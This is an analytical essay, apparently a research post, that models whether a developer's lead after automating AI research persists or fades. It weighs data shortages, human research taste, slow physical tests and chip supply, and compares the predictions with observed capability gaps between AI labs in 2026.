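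He calls the other cost a paradigm tax. Current models can work well with the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. Nobody has written that material for a method that AI has just invented, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. AI systems that match human researchers on existing methods might therefore do worse than those researchers on methods the AI invented, at least until the systems can learn more from less data or generate enough practice material.

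Davidson expects progress to keep accelerating because both obstacles make every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, data problems lengthen one step from four months to six and the next from one month to one and a half, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if data shortages made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

In the growth equation, this multiplies the speed of research by a constant below 1. That changes neither r nor σ, so the long-run capability ratio stays the same, but the peak is lower. In the worked example with a six-month head start and σ at 0.71, the ratio peaked at 4.6. If data problems slow progress after automation by a factor of 1.5, the peak is 3.3, and if they slow it by a factor of 2, the peak is 2.7.

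The assumption that the thinking needed per example stays constant is doubtful. If it rises with each step beyond human level, r falls and progress may never accelerate. The thinking also uses chips, so part of the data shortage becomes a compute shortage. Davidson notes that developers already have data near expert quality in many areas, and he finds it plausible that software progress in those areas has not slowed, which would suggest a small effect. He also grants that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

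Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects missing data to be a more lasting limit. He argues that models become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs the internet contains writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example does not help if there are no examples. He doubts that simulation can supply them, because a simulated market or election would have to contain the preferences of people who have not yet acted.

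Reed also thinks an AI system working alone in a data centre could not tell whether it was improving. His evidence is that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. He says his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

Davidson answers that learning methods transfer between fields even though trained models often don't. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the same method, AlphaZero, produced systems that mastered each game. He therefore expects AI researchers to find a method that learns as efficiently as a person, and then to use it to train AI for each job with about as much data as a person needs. A thousand people in one job, recording their screens and wearing cameras, would supply 300 years of experience in four months. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise such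 a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Davidson has the better argument about AI research, because a developer can watch its AI researchers and measure whether they improve. Reed told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that even this work depends on unrecorded skills, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. He thinks many small delays could stretch the takeoff by several years. His case is stronger for selling, negotiating or fighting, where a developer can't reliably check success inside a data centre. The leader might therefore gain a large advantage in software research and a much smaller one in the other activities.

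### What data costs and who can get it

The spending figures are rough. According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, and some guesses are that around 20% of their compute is used to generate data. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, generating data accounts for about 13% of the total, close to the weight of 0.1 used above.

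Forethought reports that Mercor, a marketplace for expert workers, reached yearly revenue of roughly $2 billion by mid-2026, and that Surge AI's revenue was around $1 billion. These figures overstate what developers pay for expert work because they include less skilled work, the companies' own margins and sales to other customers.

Public text is available to every developer, so a shortage of it limits leaders and followers alike and narrows the gap. Followers can also buy much of the training material that experts produce. Trajectory Labs, for example, builds training environments (simulated tasks with built-in rewards) for several leading developers. But its head, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that his work depends on experts in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of top ones is limited. A leader that outbids everyone for these experts would make it harder for followers to hire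 them.

The follower may face a looser limit if it can use the leader's models. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Transformer reports that distillation can multiply smaller companies' compute severalfold, and that Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly distilled its models. Distillation would help the follower most once the leader passes human level, because the leader's answers would then provide the superhuman examples that the leader had to produce at great cost. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use.

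Records from users and businesses are the data most likely to stay private to one developer. If better models attract more users, who supply more data, the leader's advantage compounds, as it does when better software reduces the resources each experiment needs. If data is the scarce input and grows as $A^{0.5}$, a leader that would otherwise have twice the follower's data ends up 8 times ahead instead of 2.3 times.

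Many businesses would not want a developer to train a model on their records and then sell it to their competitors, and Forethought notes that developers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson expects exclusive deals, in which only the company that supplied the data can use the model trained on it. Such deals would bring the leading developer revenue but little general advantage.

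Companies might also hold out for a better price. In Davidson's example, three sandwich firms earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third firm captures $4 of that and leaves only $1, so the two firms don't gain by selling. If businesses refuse every developer, the leader and the follower lack the same data, and the gap is smaller than it would be if only one of them had it.

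A follower could also spend the leader's six-month head start collecting data to use after it automates, because recording people at work does not require advanced AI.

### Human judgement

Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI researchers call the ability to make such choices well "research taste."

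The evidence on models' research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, the Mythos Preview model beat the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also report that recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. A study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Anthropic's result is the most direct evidence that models are gaining taste, but it comes from the company that makes the model. It may also be weak evidence of how well models choose a long-term research direction, which can take a year to prove right or wrong.

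Reported speed-ups give a rough idea of how much of the work still needs people. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which would mean that people still did a quarter of the work if AI did its part instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. On the same assumptions, the speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey would leave people with between 50% and 71%. The true shares would be lower because AI takes time too, and higher if workers overestimate how much it helps them.

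Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how fast research could go if people kept some tasks and machines became infinitely good at the rest. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends one third of it on machines today, and σ is 0.5.

| Share of today's human research tasks that people keep | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4.6 |
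| 50% | 9 |
| 25% | 36 |
| 10% | 225 |

These ceilings assume that the laboratory moves its money and staff to the remaining tasks. If only a few senior people have the judgement for those tasks, moving the others won't help, and the ceiling at 25% falls from 36 to 6. The value of 0.5 is also uncertain for AI. It is the median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but the underlying study looked at how different people's contributions combine, not how human and AI contributions combine.

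AI might also find ways around the tasks it does badly. Davidson expects that people will at first keep the research tasks that have little data, because they are relatively good at them. He thinks that if a developer had no people, its AI could do those tasks through constant checking and a lot of extra thinking, but much more slowly. In that case a lack of human judgement would slow research but not stop it, and the weak-link result wouldn't strictly apply.

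If judgement is the scarce input, q is the leader's supply of good senior researchers divided by the follower's. Rival firms that hire from the same pool face about the same limit, which would narrow a gap that came from chips. A national bloc that cannot recruit abroad would face a tighter limit. The leader gains most if its AI acquires the judgement first. With a weight of 0.1 on judgement, a weight of 0.5 on compute and σ at 0.71, the leader's speed ceiling would then rise from 3.6 to 5.7, while the follower's would stay at 3.6 until its own AI acquired the judgement too.

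### Tests that take time

Drugs, robots and weapons need physical tests, and some of these tests have a minimum length. A trial that measures two-year survival takes at least two years, however many patients it enrols. Transformer gives the extreme example of waiting 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also expects delays from experiments that must run one after another.

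Benjamin Jones calculates that infinitely capable AI might speed up progress by only 44% in fields that depend on laboratory equipment. His calculation sets σ at 0.5 and assumes that people keep all their present tasks and that AI can do only half of what research machines do, while equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges does the rest.

Testing in parallel helps when engineers are looking for rare failures. If a robot must fail less than once per million hours, engineers need about three million hours of testing without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets this standard. One robot would take 342 years to run that long, but ten thousand robots would take less than two weeks. However, adding robots will not quickly reveal a part that wears out after five years of use.

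Better simulation helps by removing bad candidates before testing. Suppose each drug trial takes a year and one candidate in ten works. Finding one that works takes ten years on average if candidates are tested one at a time, while testing 22 at once gives a 90% chance of at least one success after a year. If simulation raises the success rate to one in two, testing four at once is enough for at least a 90% chance. This saves the cost of 18 trials, but testing still takes a year.

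Simulations also have to be accurate, which in messy environments requires real-world data. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars followed a similar path but took decades, because safety and practical considerations limited the speed of each round of learning.

The minimum length of a test is the same for both developers, but testing may limit the follower less. A follower that can see which of the leader's products passed can skip the candidates that failed. A government that accepts riskier tests can also shorten the wait. Testing limits a follower more if it has too few laboratories, factories or patients to run many tests at once.

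Long tests limit how many product generations ahead the leader can get. If the leader has a six-month head start and must run one-year tests in sequence, it is one generation ahead for half of each year and level with the trailing developer for the other half. With one-month tests, it stays six generations ahead. If each generation doubles performance, the leader's greatest advantage is twofold with one-year tests and 64-fold with one-month tests.

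These limits apply to physical products and not directly to software, so the leader's software can pull further ahead while both developers wait for trials. Some harmful uses of software need no trial. Charles Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. His example is a bad actor using an AI with superhuman software engineering skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

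## Checking whether the leader can buy its way past the limit

When σ is below 1, the long-run capability ratio is $k^r$, so it stays bounded only if the compute ratio k does. The calculations so far have kept k fixed, but a leader with better systems can earn more, spend the money on chips and raise k.

### From better software to more chips

Suppose both developers have automated their research and have equally good software when the leader suddenly gets six times the follower's compute. With r = 1.2, the capability ratio tends to $6^{1.2}$, or about 8.6. Most of this gap opens quickly. Using the inputs from the earlier six-month example (σ = 0.71 and λ = 1), the leader is 5.0 times ahead after three months and 7.2 times ahead after a year. The leader would probably take longer to get the chips than to benefit from them. If the compute ratio k kept doubling, each doubling would multiply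 the long-run capability ratio by 2.3, and the gap would grow without bound.

The leader could use revenue from customers to buy more chips. Let v be the percentage by which a developer's revenue rises when its effective compute (training compute times software level) rises by 1%. In the six-month example, the capability ratio peaks at about 4.6. If v is 0.4 and both developers have the same training compute, the leader earns 1.8 times as much as the follower at that peak. To earn six times as much, it would need 88 times the follower's effective compute. Revenue from a short head start would therefore pay for only a modest rise in k, unless most customers switch to whichever system is best, in which case a small lead could bring in most of the market's revenue.

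A company that seems likely to lead can buy chips before it has earned the money for them, because investors fund companies based on the capability they expect. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment pays for most of their spending. A company can lose that funding if expectations fall.

### A condition for the whole loop

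In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. They derive a condition for growth to keep accelerating. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

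Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI development. They take everything that accumulates, namely software, data, training compute and research compute, and ask how much 1% more of each speeds up the accumulation of the others. Progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, which measures the strength of all the loops together, is above 1. In the notation used here, this happens when

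$$r\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) \;+\; r\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{R,K} \;>\; 1$$

Y is a country's output or one company's revenue, D is data, and each ε is the elasticity of the first variable it names with respect to the second. The first term is the software loop from earlier sections. In the middle term, better systems earn money that buys training compute and data, which raise capability without any research. In the last term, the money buys research compute, which improves the software. The condition assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more of every input.

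It becomes simpler if capability means effective compute, AI does all the research and data is left out:

$$rs + v(1+r) > 1$$

As before, s measures how strongly research effort responds to labour. When σ is below 1, s falls to 0 in the long run, and at r = 1.2 progress then accelerates if v is above 0.45. When σ is 1 and s is 0.5, v only has to exceed 0.18. So a low σ doesn't rule out acceleration if a developer can keep buying more of the scarce input.

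Nobody has published a good estimate of v, but the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite allow a rough guess. Revenue has grown about threefold a year, training compute four- to fivefold and software three- to tenfold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 50-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of effective compute growth gives a v between 0.28 and 0.44. That is above the threshold for σ = 1 and just below the one for σ below 1. Part of the revenue growth came from people learning to use AI, which would make the true v lower.

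The same threshold applies to the gap between two developers. Suppose that investors always let the leader spend twice as much per pound of revenue as the follower. If σ is below 1 and r is 1.2, the growth equations give these long-run results:

| v | Leader's compute relative to the follower's (k) | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 320 | 1,000 |
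| Above 0.45 | no bound | no bound |

With equal funding and v below 0.45, k returns to 1 and the head start fades, as it did with fixed compute. With unequal funding, small changes in v have a very large effect. The table assumes the world can supply any number of chips, which is clearly false for a k of 320.

When the leader is a national bloc, Y is its whole economy, and v is probably much smaller for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

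### When an economic lead sustains itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, models competition between two blocs. A bloc gains a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its early lead until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer bloc may be unable or unwilling to dominate the other.

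The model follows three gaps between the blocs, all in logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 2.3 means it has ten times as much. Technology (x) is how productive a bloc's methods are, deployment (z) is how widely its economy uses AI, and hardware (h) is its capacity to run AI. Once the leader's initial advantages have ended, the gaps change as follows:

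$$\dot{x} = u_x x + b\min(z,h)$$
$$\dot{z} = u_z z + e x - \tau\max(z-h,\,0)$$
$$\dot{h} = u_h h + m y$$

Each u describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative u means that the follower's imitation and investment shrink the gap, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive $u_x$ means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in a software intelligence explosion. The other letters stand for how much a bloc learns from using AI (b), how much improvements in technology expand that use (e), how strongly scarce hardware limits deployment (τ) and how much extra income goes into hardware (m).

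The gap in income per person is y. If investment responds quickly, y equals x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is scarce. If investment responds slowly, y starts at 70% of that amount and rises as the leader accumulates capital.

With plentiful hardware, the gaps shrink if both of these conditions hold:

$$u_x + u_z < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u_x u_z > be$$

If $u_x$ is positive and $u_z$ is negative, $u_x u_z$ is negative, so the gaps widen. The gaps can also widen when $u_x$ and $u_z$ are both negative, if the leader learns enough from using AI and that learning leads to enough further use. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. Slow investment delays the income gap but does not change either condition.

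When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run, and its income determines how fast its hardware grows. The gaps now shrink if

$$u_x + u_h + m < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u_x(u_h + m) > bm$$

Sytsma also requires τ to exceed $u_z$, which always holds when $u_z$ is negative. The published conditions for slow investment are longer, but they reduce to the inequality on the right whenever $u_x$ is negative, so slow investment doesn't prevent divergence here either.

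Scarce hardware can slow a leader or protect it, as two of the report's illustrative cases show. In one, each u is −0.15, b is 0.2, e is 0.4 and m is 0.05. The gaps would grow by about 13% a year with plentiful hardware, but with scarce hardware they shrink, halving in about 32 years. In the other, each u is −0.2, b and e are 0.9 and m is 0.1. Scarce hardware cuts the growth of the gaps from 70% to 15% a year. The leader's higher income lets it add hardware faster than the follower can, and the follower can't use AI more widely without more hardware. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

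With each u at −0.2 and the strongest learning effect Sytsma considers (b = 1), the moat requires m above 0.033, which corresponds to spending more than about 3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The lowest m considered, 0.003, reflects late 2025, when global cloud infrastructure spending was about $410 billion a year, or a few tenths of a percent of world output. The highest, 0.1, represents wartime mobilisation.

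### What 4,000 simulations produced

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each run, the leader had outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted 3 to 24 months and then faded. The report counts how many runs reached a 100-fold gap in income per person within 20 years. If the blocs started with equal income per person, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the trailing bloc to reach that gap.

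| Length of the early advantage | Runs reaching 100-fold, fast investment | Runs reaching 100-fold, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs. It was closing in 20–24% of runs at every length of early advantage. A longer advantage therefore made divergence more severe but hardly more common. The remaining runs were diverging slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

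$u_x$ was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs. Of the other 82, the hardware moat produced 80. The development flywheel produced only 2, because widening deployment soon reaches the hardware limit. A shorter article by the same author, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with positive $u_x$ and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

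Sytsma then restarted each of these runs from the moment the income gap passed fivefold and had the follower intervene. Under full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains for expanding its hardware. Under ecosystem containment, the follower uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit how far the leader's AI spreads to other countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold.

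| Policy | Strength | With positive $u_x$ | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped most when $u_x$ was positive. In those runs, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if it began early, and 12% of the time if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs without positive $u_x$ support this less clearly, because strong denial worked about equally well at the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

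The simulations also assume that the follower can cut the leader off. To do that, the follower would have to control something the leader needs, whereas today's best-known chip restrictions are those the United States imposes on China.

### Problems with the 100-fold figures

The share of runs that reach 100-fold depends heavily on the range for $u_x$. Sytsma drew $u_x$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should have been positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78% of those runs reached 100-fold, compared with about 5% of the rest. If $u_x$ had been positive in only a fifth of the runs, about 20% of all runs would have reached 100-fold instead of 51%. Sytsma does not present these shares as forecasts.

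In the growth equations used earlier, a head start alone never reinforces itself in the long run when σ is below 1. A reader who thinks σ is below 1 should therefore give more weight to the runs with negative $u_x$. About one in twenty of those runs reached 100-fold.

The top of the range has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from Forethought's figure for software progress, a doubling about every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. A fourfold speed-up adds 4.2 a year to the leader's growth. If half of software progress counts towards technology and a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation, 0.53 is left. But 0.53 is how much x grows each year, whereas $u_x$ is the growth per unit of x. The two are equal only when x is 1, meaning the leader is 2.7 times ahead. If x grew from there by 0.53 a year, the leader would be 38 times ahead after five years. With $u_x$ at 0.53, it would be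 1.4 million times ahead.

The equations are linear in logarithms, which makes divergence extreme. When x doubles, the ratio between the blocs is squared, so a leader that starts 1.5 times ahead is 2.3, 5.1, 26 and then about 660 times ahead after successive doublings. In reality, a follower has more to copy when it is further behind, as in Gan's model of a pause.

Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up strengthens as the gap grows, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing without limit. Its final size depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. If $u_x$ starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.04 for each unit of x, the leader ends up about 150 times ahead, compared with 7.4 times if it falls by 0.1. Nobody has measured how quickly $u_x$ falls, and the simulations assume that it stays constant.

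The main model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. An appendix relaxes this with another elasticity of substitution, between human and AI labour in the whole economy, which we can call $\sigma_H$. Let N be the amount of AI labour per human worker, measured in human equivalents. When AI labour rises by 1%, effective labour rises by w%, where

$$w = \frac{N^{\epsilon}}{1+N^{\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma_H-1}{\sigma_H}$$

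The appendix's conclusion that imperfect substitution matters less as AI labour becomes plentiful holds when $\sigma_H$ is above 1. At $\sigma_H$ = 2, w rises from 0.5 to 0.91 as N goes from 1 to 100. The opposite happens if human and AI labour are complements. At $\sigma_H$ = 0.5, w falls from 0.5 to 0.01 over the same range, and further deployment adds almost nothing to income. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks even lower, at 0.3.

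The gaps may keep growing even then. In the hardware-moat example, setting w to 0 only slows their growth from 15% to 10% a year, because better technology in the model also makes human workers more productive. Sytsma is therefore right that imperfect substitution doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage. However, the example assumes that better AI raises every human worker's productivity equally, which is doubtful if people are left with the tasks that AI can't help with.

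### How many chips the leader could get

The two blocs in the model do not compete for hardware, so the leader's purchases never reduce what the follower can buy. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar simplification when they treat Y as one company's revenue, which assumes that the company can buy more chips without much effect on prices. That assumption is reasonable for a small buyer but not for one trying to buy six times as many chips as its closest rival.

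The leader can't quickly expand world supply by spending more. According to estimates that Sytsma cites, a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* compares three ways AI can speed up its own development: better software can help within days to months, better chip designs within months, and more chips only within years.

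Another Forethought note, *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, puts the chance that each of these loops could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are its authors' judgement. If they are right, chip production is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, but it is also the slowest to start and will hardly affect k during a six-month head start.

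The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Buyers order these chips continually, so a rich leader could raise k, the ratio of its chips to the follower's, by buying a larger share of new production. Suppose the leader and the follower each own a fifth of the world's chips. Over six months the stock grows by about 82%. If the leader bought every new chip and the follower bought none, k would rise from 1 to about 5.1. If each started with a tenth, the leader would have to buy 61% of new production to reach a k of 6, again with the follower buying nothing.

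Even a leader that owns every chip the follower doesn't have can't raise k beyond a limit, which depends on the follower's share of the world's chips. If that share is f and both developers use the same proportion of their chips for research, k can be at most (1 − f)/f. With σ below 1 and r = 1.2, the limits are:

| Follower's share of the world's AI chips | Highest possible k | Long-run capability ratio |
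|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 14 |
| 5% | 19 | 34 |
| 1% | 99 | 250 |

No leader would reach these limits, because other companies also buy chips. A leader could raise k without buying more chips by moving some from customers to research, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for new ones. For the gap to grow without bound while σ is below 1, the follower's share of research compute would have to shrink towards zero.

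A shortage of any one component can limit supply. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make, so producing more processors doesn't increase the supply of finished AI chips unless the memory supply grows too. Spending more on memory would likewise help little if processors were the scarce part.

Finished chips also need data centres and electricity. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about $28 billion a year, which is small next to the $410 billion a year that the world was spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Local opposition affects every developer building in the same country, so it would lower k between two American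 companies only if the leader depended more on new sites. It matters more when the leader and the follower are in different countries.

Finance would become a limit if spending kept growing quickly. If spending tripled every year from $410 billion, it would pass a tenth of today's world output in three years, a level that Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation. Cunningham and colleagues mention forthcoming work by their co-author Basil Halperin on whether investment in AI research could "run out of GDP". Such a limit would slow both the leader and the follower.

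If compute supply grows more slowly for everyone, the same k leaves the follower further behind in time. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, a follower facing a k of 6 would be about 18 months behind in the long run, by the earlier formula. If compute only doubled each year, the lag would be 31 months, although the capability ratio would still be 8.6.

A bloc that controls chip plants could raise k by refusing to sell to the follower, without outbidding it. But k could also fall. The shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* points to China's record of deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale, which could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. A follower that built more compute than the leader would bring k below 1, and with σ below 1 its software would eventually overtake the leader's.

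## Comparing the predicted gap with the gaps observed between developers

No developer has yet automated all its research, but some already have ten times the compute of others, which allows a partial test of the equations. If developers did not copy from one another, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute would settle at a lag of ln k / n. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, that is about 23 months, much longer than the measured gaps.

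### Converting between ratios, index points and months

The slope from Cunningham and colleagues links compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. To turn points into months, one also needs the speed of the frontier, meaning the highest score any model has reached. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. If E is the ratio between two developers' effective compute, then

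$$\text{points} = 6.5\,\ln E, \qquad \text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{points}}{14}$$

A tenfold gap is therefore 15 points, or about 13 months of frontier progress, and a threefold gap is 7 points, or about six months.

The slope of 6.5 may be somewhat too high. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improves threefold, that slope implies that the frontier should rise by 17 points a year, compared with a trend of 14. Newer models have both more compute and better software, so fitting a line across models may attribute to compute some gains that came from software. A slope of 5.4 would match the trend, and a tenfold gap would then equal 12 points, or under eleven months of progress.

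The table applies the conversion to each developer's best model on the index in late June 2026, using scores from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Equivalent ratio of effective compute | Months behind at the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 5 |
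| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 11 |

The scores are so uncertain that the order in the middle of the table means little. Epoch's ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170) and GLM-5.2 (149 to 160) overlap. The order at the top also changes quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another.

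### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do, because they sometimes replace their own leading model. On Epoch's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o3-pro follows its o3. The frontier moves only about 2 points in seven weeks, so successive leaders have been nearly level.

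Gaps are wider between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI measured their average lag at 3 months, or 7 index points, in October 2025, and at 4 months, or 8 points, by May 2026.

Those two numbers do not fit together well, since 8 points is seven months of progress at the trend rate. Part of the difference exists because the frontier moves in jumps. When a closed model beats the old record by 3 points, it reaches every score in between on the same day, so a follower that later lands in that range has a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 supports the seven-month figure. It scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to score that high. *How far behind is open-source AI*, by the online author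 yaroslavvb (2026), used another composite index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points higher on that index. The 3.4 months therefore measure how old GLM-5.2's level of capability was, not how long Z.ai would need to reach Fable 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking ability, which developers can't easily train for. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month estimate comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. The 7-month estimate comes from simulated networks that a model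 must attack without help. On one network, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

AISI also warns that the result doesn't show whether open-weight developers will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, later judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at 6 to 7 months. The lag in hacking probably shrank during 2025 and early 2026, but may have stopped shrinking since.

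### Do the gaps follow compute?

The gaps observed between countries loosely match the predicted gap. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the American lead at about seven months. The difference in compute between companies can be larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

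A tenfold advantage should produce a larger gap than anyone has measured:

| Assumption about a follower with a tenth of the compute | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| It finds every software improvement itself | 23 months |
| It has the same software as the leader | 13 months |
| It has the same software and also needs a third of the compute for training | 7 months |
| Measured | 3 to 7 months |

The prediction in the first row does not depend on σ, so its failure is evidence against the assumption that followers work alone, not evidence for or against a compute bottleneck. Even copying all the leader's algorithms would not be enough to match the observed gap, because the follower would still train on a tenth of the compute, so something else has to make up for the training compute it lacks. The factor of three in the third row is chosen to fit the observed gap, although it agrees with the several-fold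 saving that Epoch AI attributes to training on a stronger model's answers.

Individual models show the same thing. The next table compares five models with GPT-5, released in August 2025, using Epoch's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute relative to GPT-5 | Points relative to GPT-5, predicted from compute alone | Actual points relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
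| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 7.6 | +13 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 0.23 | −9.6 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.06 | −18 | −3.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.09 | −16 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 0.15 | −12 | −0.3 |

The later models had better software to draw on, but that explains only part of their success. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than 14 points above what its compute predicted. Even if software improved tenfold a year, the four months after GPT-5 would account for less than 5 of those points. Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but a twofold error in any of them would move a prediction by only 4.5 points.

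Benchmarks may overstate the followers' success. Epoch AI cautions that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and it reports some evidence of this among open-weight models. AISI's tests make it likely that at least some of the followers' success in hacking is real.

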